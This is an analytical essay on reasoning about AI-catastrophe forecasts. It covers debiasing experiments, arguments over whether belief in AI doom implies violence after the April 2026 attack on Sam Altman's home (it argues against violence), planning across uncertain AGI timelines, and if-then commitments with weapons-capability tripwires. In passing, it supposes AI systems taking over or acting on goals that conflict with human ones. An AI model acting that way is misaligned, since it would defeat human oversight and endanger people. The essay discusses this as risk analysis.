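Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work. Hirt and Markman cite a 1984 study in which warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased made no difference, while explicitly telling them to consider the opposite did. More recent work suggests that people who expect to justify their judgments to others can avoid some biases. But adding the note "this is only a scenario" probably offers little protection, since the people who read the psychiatric case histories also knew that the events were hypothetical.

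Hirt and Markman tested a better remedy by having people explain a second outcome as well. In the firefighter experiment, this brought the average estimates back to between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two relationships the students had explained. Students who had explained nothing averaged 0.32. The second explanation removed the effect of the first and left the students with whatever they had believed about firefighters beforehand. Psychologists call such a judgment "debiased", but the estimates were still wrong, because the test answers showed no correlation at all.

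In another experiment, run during the 1993 baseball season, 115 people who followed baseball read about the seven teams in one division. Some of them imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explained why. Some of that group then did the same for another team. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would really finish first.

| Which team's victory people explained | Average estimate of the Expos' chance |
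|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team, and new teams usually do terribly. People asked to explain a Marlins victory found it so implausible that the exercise barely reduced their confidence in the Expos. Explaining a victory by the Cardinals or the Cubs, who were believable winners, removed most or all of the effect. It also reminded people of teams they hadn't been asked about. They ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading at the time and went on to win the division, above the Expos.

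The jump from 46% to 69% multiplied the odds of an Expos victory by about 2.6. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an hour spent imagining a catastrophe did the same to the odds of the catastrophe. The councillor's credence would rise from 20% to about 39%. A sceptic who put the risk from AI at 0.12% would end up at about 0.31%. In Jones's main case, spending on safety becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.25%, so the sceptic would go from rejecting that spending to supporting it without having learned anything new about the risk.

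To guard against this, the councillors could write down how likely they think the flood is before they start, and explain any change before they vote. Remembering the weak spot in the bank would be a good reason for a change, but a feeling that the flood seems more real would not. They could also spend part of the hour explaining how the town might stay dry, perhaps because the winter is mild or the reservoir upstream takes the extra water. An experiment from 1982 suggests they could do this even before the hydrologist presents her data. People who explained both possible relationships before they saw any evidence did as well as people who explained the second one afterwards.

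The survival stories that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe could serve this purpose in the AI debate. A group that has spent the morning on how AI might destroy humanity could spend the afternoon on how a ban might hold, or how people might succeed in aligning AI with human goals. But the exercise may be least useful to people who are nearly certain of doom, even though they most need it. In the baseball experiment, the less plausible people found a win by the second team, the more highly they rated the Expos' chances. People nearly certain of doom may find every survival story as implausible as those participants found a Marlins victory. They would do better to choose the story themselves, as one group of baseball followers did, and pick the one they find easiest to believe.

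*Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reports that a later experiment repeated the finding about plausibility. Litchfield and Fan tested whether the remedy also works when nobody supplies a list of possible answers, as is usual outside a laboratory. Their participants read about a manager of some 100 burger restaurants who complains that her staff are lazy and steal food. Asking for more than one explanation made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for more information, and improved the quality of their alternative explanations. But it could also make them feel they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations. Similarly, a council that has written convincing stories about both a flood and a dry winter may feel well prepared and forget to ask a hydrologist for the current river level.

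## If the conclusion is extreme, does that count against the forecast or the people who believe it?

While the council waits for the hydrologist's figures, two residents interrupt. One says that councillors who really expected a flood would cross the river tonight and break the far bank, drowning the village there instead. They haven't, so the resident concludes they must be pretending. The other says that a coming flood would justify breaking the far bank, but that drowning a village is monstrous, so the forecast must be wrong, or the hydrologist should at least stop repeating it.

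People who warn that AI may wipe out humanity hear both arguments, with violence against AI developers in place of the broken bank.

### The dispute of April 2026

According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that the attack hurt nobody and that the man was allegedly carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

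Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed "doomers", a mocking name for people with a high P(doom), for the attack on Altman. Wright (2026) reports in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Krishnan called it "the logical outcome" of the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Within days, an essay titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* appeared online. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". But Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2015 Altman himself called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

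### Two arguments and what they leave out

The *sincerity argument* is about the people who make the forecast:

1. Anyone who believed that AI would kill everyone would support violence to stop it.
2. These people condemn violence.
3. So they don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

The *rejection argument* is about the forecast itself:

1. If AI were going to kill everyone, violence to stop it would be justified.
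2. Violence isn't justified.
3. So AI isn't going to kill everyone, or at least nobody should say that it is.

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected examples of how critics respond to people who fear an AI catastrophe. One critic told them to "have the courage of your convictions" or be quiet. Another wrote that anyone who expects AI leaders to cause human extinction must think it right to kill them, and that denying this is "not coherent". Mowshowitz calls this a trap, because believers who endorse violence are dangerous and everyone else can ignore those who don't.

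The critics do start from something most people accept, which is that violence is sometimes right in defence of others. If a man were about to tip poison into the town's reservoir, few people would blame a passer-by for knocking him down. But the passer-by can see what the man is doing, has no time to call the police, and will save the town by stopping him. To reach the same verdict about AI, the critics need four premises that they seldom state:

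1. Violence would work.
2. No better means exist.
3. High stakes override the moral rule against violence.
4. One person's credence in the forecast entitles that person to act alone.

Someone who rejects any one of these can believe the forecast and still condemn the attack on Altman's home.

### Would violence work?

Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence couldn't prevent the catastrophe he fears. He argued that if one AI company closed, others would buy the chips it would have bought, and if a leading executive tried to shut down his own laboratory, his employers would replace him. Stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared the critics' reasoning to asking how sure you must be that your child has cancer before you start killing puppies, which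 wouldn't cure the cancer however sure you were.

A reader thought this comparison missed how an attacker might reason. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker might hope to at least gain time. Yudkowsky's point about replacement answers that hope better.

In the threshold formula, *f* is the share of the loss that an action averts. If *f* is zero, no credence is high enough to justify the action. If violence makes the catastrophe more likely, *f* is negative, and the people with the highest P(doom) have the most reason to oppose violence. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and violence would add 1% to it. Someone whose credence is 2% would calculate an expected harm of 0.2, and someone whose credence is 95% would calculate 9.5, not counting the victims of the violence itself.

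The essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives reasons to expect *f* to be negative. China's government would probably refuse to deal with any movement linked to violence, which could end hopes of an international agreement. AI companies would probably cancel outside audits, and politicians would cancel meetings. The essay adds that things can get worse even for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 98%, because a rise to 99% would halve humanity's chance of survival.

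The historical evidence is less decisive. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones, especially in countries with working police forces. One of his readers who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests probably don't work, but gave only a 40% chance that they backfire. Another suspected that the record is biased, because movements that win by violence later hide or excuse it. These doubts don't affect the argument that AI companies and their staff are replaceable.

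### Are there better means?

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would confine the most powerful AI chips to supervised data centres. He cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. He writes that people in 1945 who feared every country would get the bomb built a coalition and then a system of international controls, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. Those controls greatly slowed the spread of the weapons.

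Some critics reply that Yudkowsky already supports violence, because in 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He answers that lawful force comes from a short list of known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. A reader objected that states can be capricious too. Some are, which is a reason to hold them to their own rules. But someone can consistently support an enforced treaty and condemn a private attack, just as people can support prisons and condemn kidnapping.

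People can also accept the forecast but reject the treaty, perhaps because an airstrike on a nuclear power might start a war. Liron Shapira and John Alioto spent part of their debate about the *Time* article on whether the policy is bad "conditional on high P(doom)". That question separates the quality of the remedy from the size of the danger, a distinction missing from Krishnan's remark about a "logical outcome".

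Frightened people may still lose faith in lawful means. Wright thinks some are enraged because they sense that rich people are blocking regulation for their own benefit. He mentions OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a concern that enthusiasts make people desperate by describing the spread of AI as inevitable. A desperate person may not recognize that if the spread of AI is inevitable, violence can't stop it.

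### Do the stakes override the rule, and who decides?

Mowshowitz thinks violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Some critics infer that anyone who dwells on its ineffectiveness would be willing to use it if it worked. He replies that people dwell on the ineffectiveness because it is less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that violence would be immoral.

Believing in a danger doesn't commit anyone to supporting every way of averting it. Suppose five patients will die without transplants, and a surgeon could save them by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Most people think she mustn't, and nobody takes this as a sign that they doubt the patients are ill.

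Some philosophers think that moral rules can be broken when enough lives are at stake, and eight billion lives would surely be enough. These philosophers can't condemn violence just by citing a rule against it, so they need one of the other replies. Mowshowitz quotes one from Soares: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Even someone who thinks the rule could be overridden has to ask who may decide when it is. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly convincing themselves that violence would save the world, and each acts on their own judgment, the chance that at least one attacks somebody is 63%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When anyone may act alone, the decision falls to whoever makes the biggest mistake. Estimates of P(doom) differ so much that some people must be very wrong, in one direction or the other.

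If a person's own forecast were enough to justify violence, it would justify violence by AI's supporters as well as its opponents. Mowshowitz describes AI enthusiasts who have threatened their opponents on the theory that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer.

### Is the believer sincere?

Condemning violence is evidence of insincerity only if pretenders do it more often than sincere believers do. Suppose a critic thinks a campaigner is 50% likely to be sincere. If 99% of sincere believers and 99.9% of pretenders would condemn violence, then hearing the campaigner condemn it should lower the critic's estimate to 49.8%. If only 20% of sincere believers would condemn it, the estimate should fall to about 17%. So the sincerity argument works only for a critic who already assumes that most sincere believers would favour violence. The argument also implies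 that carrying out an attack is the strongest evidence of sincere belief, even when the attacker is in acute psychosis.

How people spend their time and money is a better test of sincerity. Someone who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to campaign for a ban has made a sacrifice that a pretender would usually avoid. But here too the critic has to work out what a sincere person would do. AI researchers who fear extinction and keep building AI often say that if they resigned, others would take their places. Yudkowsky agrees, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". If this argument explains why someone who fears extinction doesn't attack a laboratory, it may also explain why someone else with the same fear works in one. Campaigners who rely on it should therefore be slow to accuse these researchers of lying about their fears.

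A forecaster's sincerity doesn't settle whether the forecast is true, either. A hydrologist may honestly warn of a flood that never comes, or invent a warning to get a bigger budget and turn out to be right.

### Is the forecast true?

Yudkowsky says that rejecting a forecast because someone could use it to argue for violence is a fallacy of appeal to consequences. He jokes that the argument would work only if the laws of physics prevented anything that could be used to argue for violence from being true. Turing had noticed a similar inference among people who disliked the idea of thinking machines.

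An unacceptable conclusion can be good evidence against a *moral* premise. For example, if we should always do whatever saves the most lives, then given the facts about her patients, the surgeon should kill the visitor. Many people conclude that the principle is false or needs an exception. That is reasonable, because our judgments about particular cases are among the best evidence we have about moral principles, though they aren't evidence about factual premises, such as the condition of the patients' kidneys.

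Evidence counts against a factual claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. The resident would be just as horrified at drowning the village whether or not the river was about to rise, so his horror can't help him predict whether it will. Likewise, violence against AI researchers is equally repugnant whether or not AI is safe.

A defender of the rejection argument might point out that if the forecast and the moral premise together imply something false, at least one of them must be false. That's correct, but logic alone doesn't settle which one to give up. (The miners case casts doubt even on whether one of them must be false, since what people ought to do can depend on what they know.) Someone certain of the moral premise would have to give up the forecast. But that premise depends on the four unstated ones, and it would be strange to be surer of all of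 them than of any claim about AI that the evidence supports.

A moral judgment can, however, be evidence about the facts if it comes from someone who knows them. Suppose the engineer at the mine knows where the miners are and wants to save them all. If she tells the rescuers that they ought not to block shaft A, they can infer that the miners probably aren't in it. But people who condemn violence against AI researchers didn't reach that view by discovering that AI is safe, and they would hold it even if AI were dangerous.

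A person who reasons their way towards an atrocity should recheck every step, including the forecast, because people who reach such conclusions have often made a mistake. If the forecast turns out to rest on weak evidence, that is the reason to doubt it, not the violence of the conclusion.

### Is it dangerous to say so?

A forecast can be true and sincere and still help push someone into violence. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, interviewed by Goldman (2026) for *Pause AI and Stop AI*, said that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody explicitly calls for violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, the extremism researcher Abrams (2026) proposes that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, and so become readier to support or commit extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and Ted Kaczynski,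 whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly 20 years. She blames much of the current mood on the leaders of AI companies, who have made some of the most alarming statements themselves.

Abrams chose cases in which apocalyptic believers did turn violent. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of those people attack anyone. So the belief is a very poor predictor of violence. But it could still matter when roughly 100 million adults hold it. If even one in ten million of them turned violent, there would be ten attackers.

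Such attacks can have other motives too. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The shooter left a note that read "No data centers" and didn't mention extinction. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate it or pause its development. He added that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment.

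Wright thinks speakers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, but that it is still fair to ask whether their words make violence more likely. Mowshowitz tells campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if the campaigners think it's accurate. But he thinks people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect and doesn't accuse anyone of murder.

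Whether a warning is worth its dangers depends on how likely it is to be true. Shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre may cause a deadly crush, and whether someone should do it depends largely on whether there is a fire. So people who want the AI forecast kept quiet have to address the evidence for it. Yudkowsky says society shouldn't let important speech be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". People who find the forecast plausible will agree, but those who find it baseless will see only the danger of voicing it.

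Critics who call violence the logical conclusion of the forecast risk encouraging it. A frightened listener may already believe that AI will kill everyone, and the critics supply the premise that leads from that belief to violence. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation takes constant effort.

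The campaign group Stop AI says the accused man joined its online forum months before the attack and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Goldman reports that someone firmly told him it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but members may also have lost a chance to argue him out of violence.

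## Should one plan only for the futures in which one's efforts can succeed?

People who expect a catastrophe and reject violence still have to choose which lawful efforts are worth making. A councillor deciding where to put the town's sandbags might reason that the town will be fine without them if the winter is dry, and that if the river rises by four metres, it will pour over any wall the volunteers can build. She would conclude that the sandbags matter only if the river rises by about two metres, so she may as well suppose that it will and plan for that.

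In the AI debate, people reason this way about how hard it is to make AI safe. They reason that their work won't change the outcome if it's easy, because humanity will survive anyway, or if it's impossible, because humanity will die out anyway. So they suppose it's difficult but possible, and choose their work on that basis.

People who plan only for futures in which their efforts can succeed are right that effort achieves most when the outcome could go either way. Suppose a research programme doubles humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If the chance of survival is 50%, the programme raises it to about 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the programme adds only about 1 point, and if it is 99%, about half a point.

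But the probability of each future matters too. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 5% chance that humanity has even odds of survival, and a 95% chance that it has only a 1% chance of survival. The hopeful possibility adds 0.05 × 16.7, or 0.83 points, to the programme's average gain, and the grim one adds 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93 points. So more than half of the average gain comes from the grim possibility, which the pessimist was tempted to ignore.

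### Probability times difference

The correct rule is to multiply the probability of each future by the difference a plan would make there, then add up the results. In this example with made-up numbers, a donor can pay for a new way of testing AI systems or for a campaign to slow AI development. The last two columns give the percentage points each would add to humanity's chance of survival.

| Making AI safe is | Probability | The test adds | The slowdown adds |
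|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Difficult | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| Nearly impossible | 30% | 0 | 4 |

Test: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Slowdown: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.7

A donor who supposes that safety is difficult will choose the test, which helps twice as much as the slowdown in that future. But the slowdown is better overall because it also helps in the other two futures.

The shortcut ranks plans correctly if none of them makes any difference in the futures left out, but it still exaggerates what each plan is worth. The test adds 2 points, not 10, and the donor needs the smaller figure to decide whether to fund the test or spend the money on something else. The value of the alternatives may also depend on which of these futures occurs. If the donor gives up on AI as hopeless and buys malaria nets instead, and AI then kills everyone, the nets will have given the children only a few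 more years.

### Hopeful assumptions

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI, and he warned against a common way of coping with that thought. Someone invents a scheme for saving the world, hears good reasons why it will fail, and replies that if it fails we'll all die anyway, so we may as well assume it will work.

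Yudkowsky expected that if humanity survived at all, it would be because the pessimists had been wrong about something in a way that made the problem easier. Nobody can predict what that surprise will be. People with an accurate picture of the world and resources in reserve might be able to use it, while people who had staked everything on one scheme would need it to be the surprise they had assumed.

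He also thought that people rarely stop at one hopeful assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that governments will cooperate, that AI will improve slowly and that a simple safety technique will work. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of futures. A fourth would reduce that to 0.16%. A plan that adds 50 percentage points to the chance of survival, but only in the 0.8% of futures where all three hold, adds 0.4 points overall, which is less than a plan that adds half a point in every future.

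If the assumptions are linked, as the survival stories may be, all three might hold in more futures, perhaps 5%. People seldom calculate this, because each new assumption seems to have no downside. A researcher who is already reasoning about an imagined world finds another fact that would guarantee failure there, and assumes that away too. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were ever a good argument for staking everything on an unlikely assumption, you could use it only once.

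Such schemes can also do harm when their assumptions are false, and an inventor who looks only at the futures where the scheme works will miss that harm. Suppose a scheme would add 30 points in the 5% of futures where it works, but subtract 2 points in the rest by wasting money and goodwill. Weighted by probability, the gain is 1.5 points and the loss is 1.9, so humanity would be better off without the scheme.

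Yudkowsky went further and said that in a field as untested as this one, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. This is a useful warning against optimism but a poor rule for choosing between plans, because it would give nearly all of them the same score.

Yudkowsky proposed that people should try to help humanity "die with dignity", with dignity measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling the odds earns one point, however low they were. The aim was to give people something they could achieve without believing anything false. Ranking plans by dignity gives the same order as ranking them by the overall chance of survival, because one rises whenever the other does. But the points don't measure how much a plan is worth. With eight billion people alive, going from one chance in a million to two saves 8,000 lives on average, while going from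 50% to 67% saves 1.3 billion, though each earns about one point. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his own life, working himself close to exhaustion when he thought humanity's chances were near 50% and easing off when he thought they were much worse.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the strategy but disliked the slogan, which called to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an *out* is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player with three outs in a deck of 40 has a 7.5% chance of drawing one on her next turn. If every cautious move is certain to lose, she should play as though she will draw one.

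This resembles the reasoning that Yudkowsky condemned, but the player knows what is in her deck and knows that caution will lose. Readers of the post objected that nobody knows either of these things about AI. If, for example, there is a 10% chance that a player's opponent is weaker than she thinks, and cautious play would then win, the bold move gives up her best chance. Similarly, someone pursuing the one escape route they can see may block others they haven't noticed.

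Ladish rejected the idea of assuming that one unlikely scheme will work. Playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, by searching for better safety methods, talented researchers or policies that would gain time. Ladish also distinguished between a comfortable assumption and a step that any successful plan would need. Suppose survival requires three independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success. A researcher who raises the chance of one step to 30% raises the overall chance from 0.8% to 1.2%. That may well be worth a career, but the researcher should count the gain as 0.4 percentage points, not the 10 it would be if the other two steps were certain.

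One reader worried that the phrase would encourage desperate plans. Doing huge damage is much easier than making AI safe, so even a few people with a destructive "out" could outweigh many with sensible ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This is only partly reassuring, because the cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

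Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, supposed that humanity was probably doomed and still argued against retreat, because if everyone who could help went home to spend the last ten years with their families, nobody would be ready to use a lucky break. He thought good plans for a doomed world and a hopeful one were much the same, since in both it helps to gain skills, build competent organisations and train researchers. Where that is true, people needn't decide which world they are in. Turner also suggested listing the possible lucky breaks by probability, working out what each would require, and training a mix of researchers to match, which applies the rule of probability times difference to a whole field.

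The overlap breaks down when time is short. Training a researcher takes years, and the training is wasted if powerful AI arrives before it ends.

### Planning for an unknown date

Some people argue that we should act as though powerful AI will arrive very soon, because only people already at work could help if it arrived in two years, while others would have time to prepare if it took twenty. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has special advantages, since it is more concrete, fewer people do it, and it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. Ord thinks governments still give too little attention to the possibility of an early arrival.

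These are good reasons to think that effort makes more difference if AI comes early. Early dates therefore deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them, but that doesn't justify ignoring later dates.

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues for planning across a wide range of arrival dates for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He thinks it is as likely to arrive before 2038 as after, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He compares a politician who picks a convenient date from such a range to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts say there's a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't carry on as if there will be none, even though the experts also think that possible. Waiting for the experts to agree won't help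 either, because they will probably still disagree when the event arrives.

Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now thinks he overrated this argument. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the book would otherwise be worth twice as much as his best quick project, that risk would reduce it to 1.6 times as much.

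But quick work may be worth more now than it will be later, because so few people are doing it. If that doubled the value of Ord's quick project, the project would be worth more than the book, by 2 to 1.6. Ord accepts that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they consider both points.

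The world would also be different if AI arrived late. By 2035, Ord points out, the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, China may make better chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. So people who plan for late dates should be slower to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge today. Some projects make sense on only one schedule. Ord told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American systems would be pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

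No one person can prepare well for every arrival date, so Ord suggests that people specialise and that the community cover the whole range. In March he feared that those already working on AI risk were betting on an early arrival rather than only insuring against one.

### A date that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had already moved to 2028 when the scenario was published. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Many readers took the year as a firm prediction.

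AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved both dates forward by about a year and a half.

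| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates kept changing. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%. That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) forecast when an easier milestone would be reached, the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. The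 three forecasters said they were somewhat more confident than before because three different methods had given similar dates.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From these estimates, they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They call for an urgent pause because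 they think companies are not on course to make such a system safe and China could probably steal the method for building it.

Imagine a student who treats Kokotajlo's median as a fixed date each time she makes a decision. In January 2024 the date is 2027, so she turns down a four-year doctorate because it would end too late. In January 2026 the date is December 2030, so she starts one. By November she has done less than a year of it, and the forecasters say AGI may well arrive before 2028. If she had accepted the place in 2024, she would be nearly three years in.

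The forecasters never recommended planning like this, and they repeatedly said they were very unsure. The distribution Ord quoted in March 2026 had Kokotajlo's median at 2030, but also a 27% chance of AGI by 2028. A student who looked at the whole distribution would have seen that it gave AGI more than a one in four chance of arriving before she graduated. She might still have started the doctorate, but she could have chosen a topic that would be useful after one year as well as after four.

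Campaigners who commit to a date have a similar problem. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the destruction of humanity, partly because they compared his old most likely year with his new median. Ord warned in March that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would dismiss the whole concern. A campaigner who had told everyone to relax in January would have had to warn them again in November.

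Other people also revised their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. The forecasters' November date may also move again. Their model gave almost no probability to what happened between August and November, which suggests that even a published range can be too narrow.

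Another invented example shows how to plan when the date may move. A foundation can spend its money on quick projects, slow ones such as training researchers, or a mixture. Spending half the money on either kind does more than half the good of spending all of it on that kind, because the foundation funds the best projects first. The table gives the good done, in arbitrary units.

| How the foundation spends | If AI arrives within five years | If AI arrives later | Average if an early arrival has a 20% chance | Average if it has a 65% chance |
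|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on quick projects | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| All on slow projects | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.75 |
| Half on each | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.35 |

At Ord's figure of 20%, slow projects are slightly better than the mixture. But if the foundation commits all its money to them and the chance then rises to 65%, it can expect to do less than half the good it had hoped for. The mixture loses much less and is the best choice at any chance between 25% and 67%. A foundation that was sure AI would arrive within five years should still spend everything on quick projects, and one that expected new evidence soon might keep some money back.

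The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they describe only some possible futures, like the date Garrabrant's forecaster gave when she ruled out a war. People campaigning for a pause can use them to judge how soon they need to win. If they win, AGI will arrive later, and they will need plans for using the extra time.

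## Can people who disagree about the forecast agree on promises that depend on it?

The councillors could avoid betting on a forecast by voting to empty the hospital if a gauge at a bridge upstream shows that the water has reached three metres. The councillor who expects a flood will get her evacuation if she is right. The one who thinks the river will never rise that far expects to pay only for somebody to read the gauge.

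This is an *if-then commitment*, a promise made in advance to take a stated measure if a stated danger sign appears. It also helps with detachment. The miners case showed that people can go badly wrong by acting on "if *p*, we ought to do X" when they are unsure of *p*, but can safely act on it once they know *p*. With an if-then commitment, *p* can be a gauge reading, which anybody can know. How good the promise is then depends on how reliably the reading indicates a flood.

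### The weapons adviser

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI companies in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is an AI model that advises people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

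The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. If a model has this ability, its developer must make sure that even a determined user would fail to get weapons advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as the model got close to the tripwire.

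The ideal test would ask novices to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Researchers could instead give novices laboratory tasks that are similarly hard but use a harmless substitute. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers used tests that were much easier to run, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that does well might still be useless in a laboratory, so the questions can't establish which of the high-scoring models are dangerous.

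Tests can underestimate a model if the testers don't know how to get the best out of it, or overestimate it if it memorised similar questions during training. Karnofsky recommends leaving a margin for error, so that the developer acts when the model seems near the tripwire rather than clearly past it.

### When a sceptic should sign

Karnofsky thinks such a promise could appeal to people who expect the dangerous ability soon, because they expect the promise to lead to real safeguards. It could also appeal to people who think the ability may never come, because they expect the promise to require little beyond some testing.

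Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will spend 2 testing 20 models over several years, and that the safeguards would cost 100. A sceptic thinks there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the models will have the dangerous ability. If the tests never make mistakes, the sceptic expects the promise to cost 2 + 0.005 × 100 = 2.5.

Now suppose each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the expected cost rises to about 36, nearly all of it from false alarms. A margin for error makes this worse for the sceptic because it deliberately sets off the alarm earlier.

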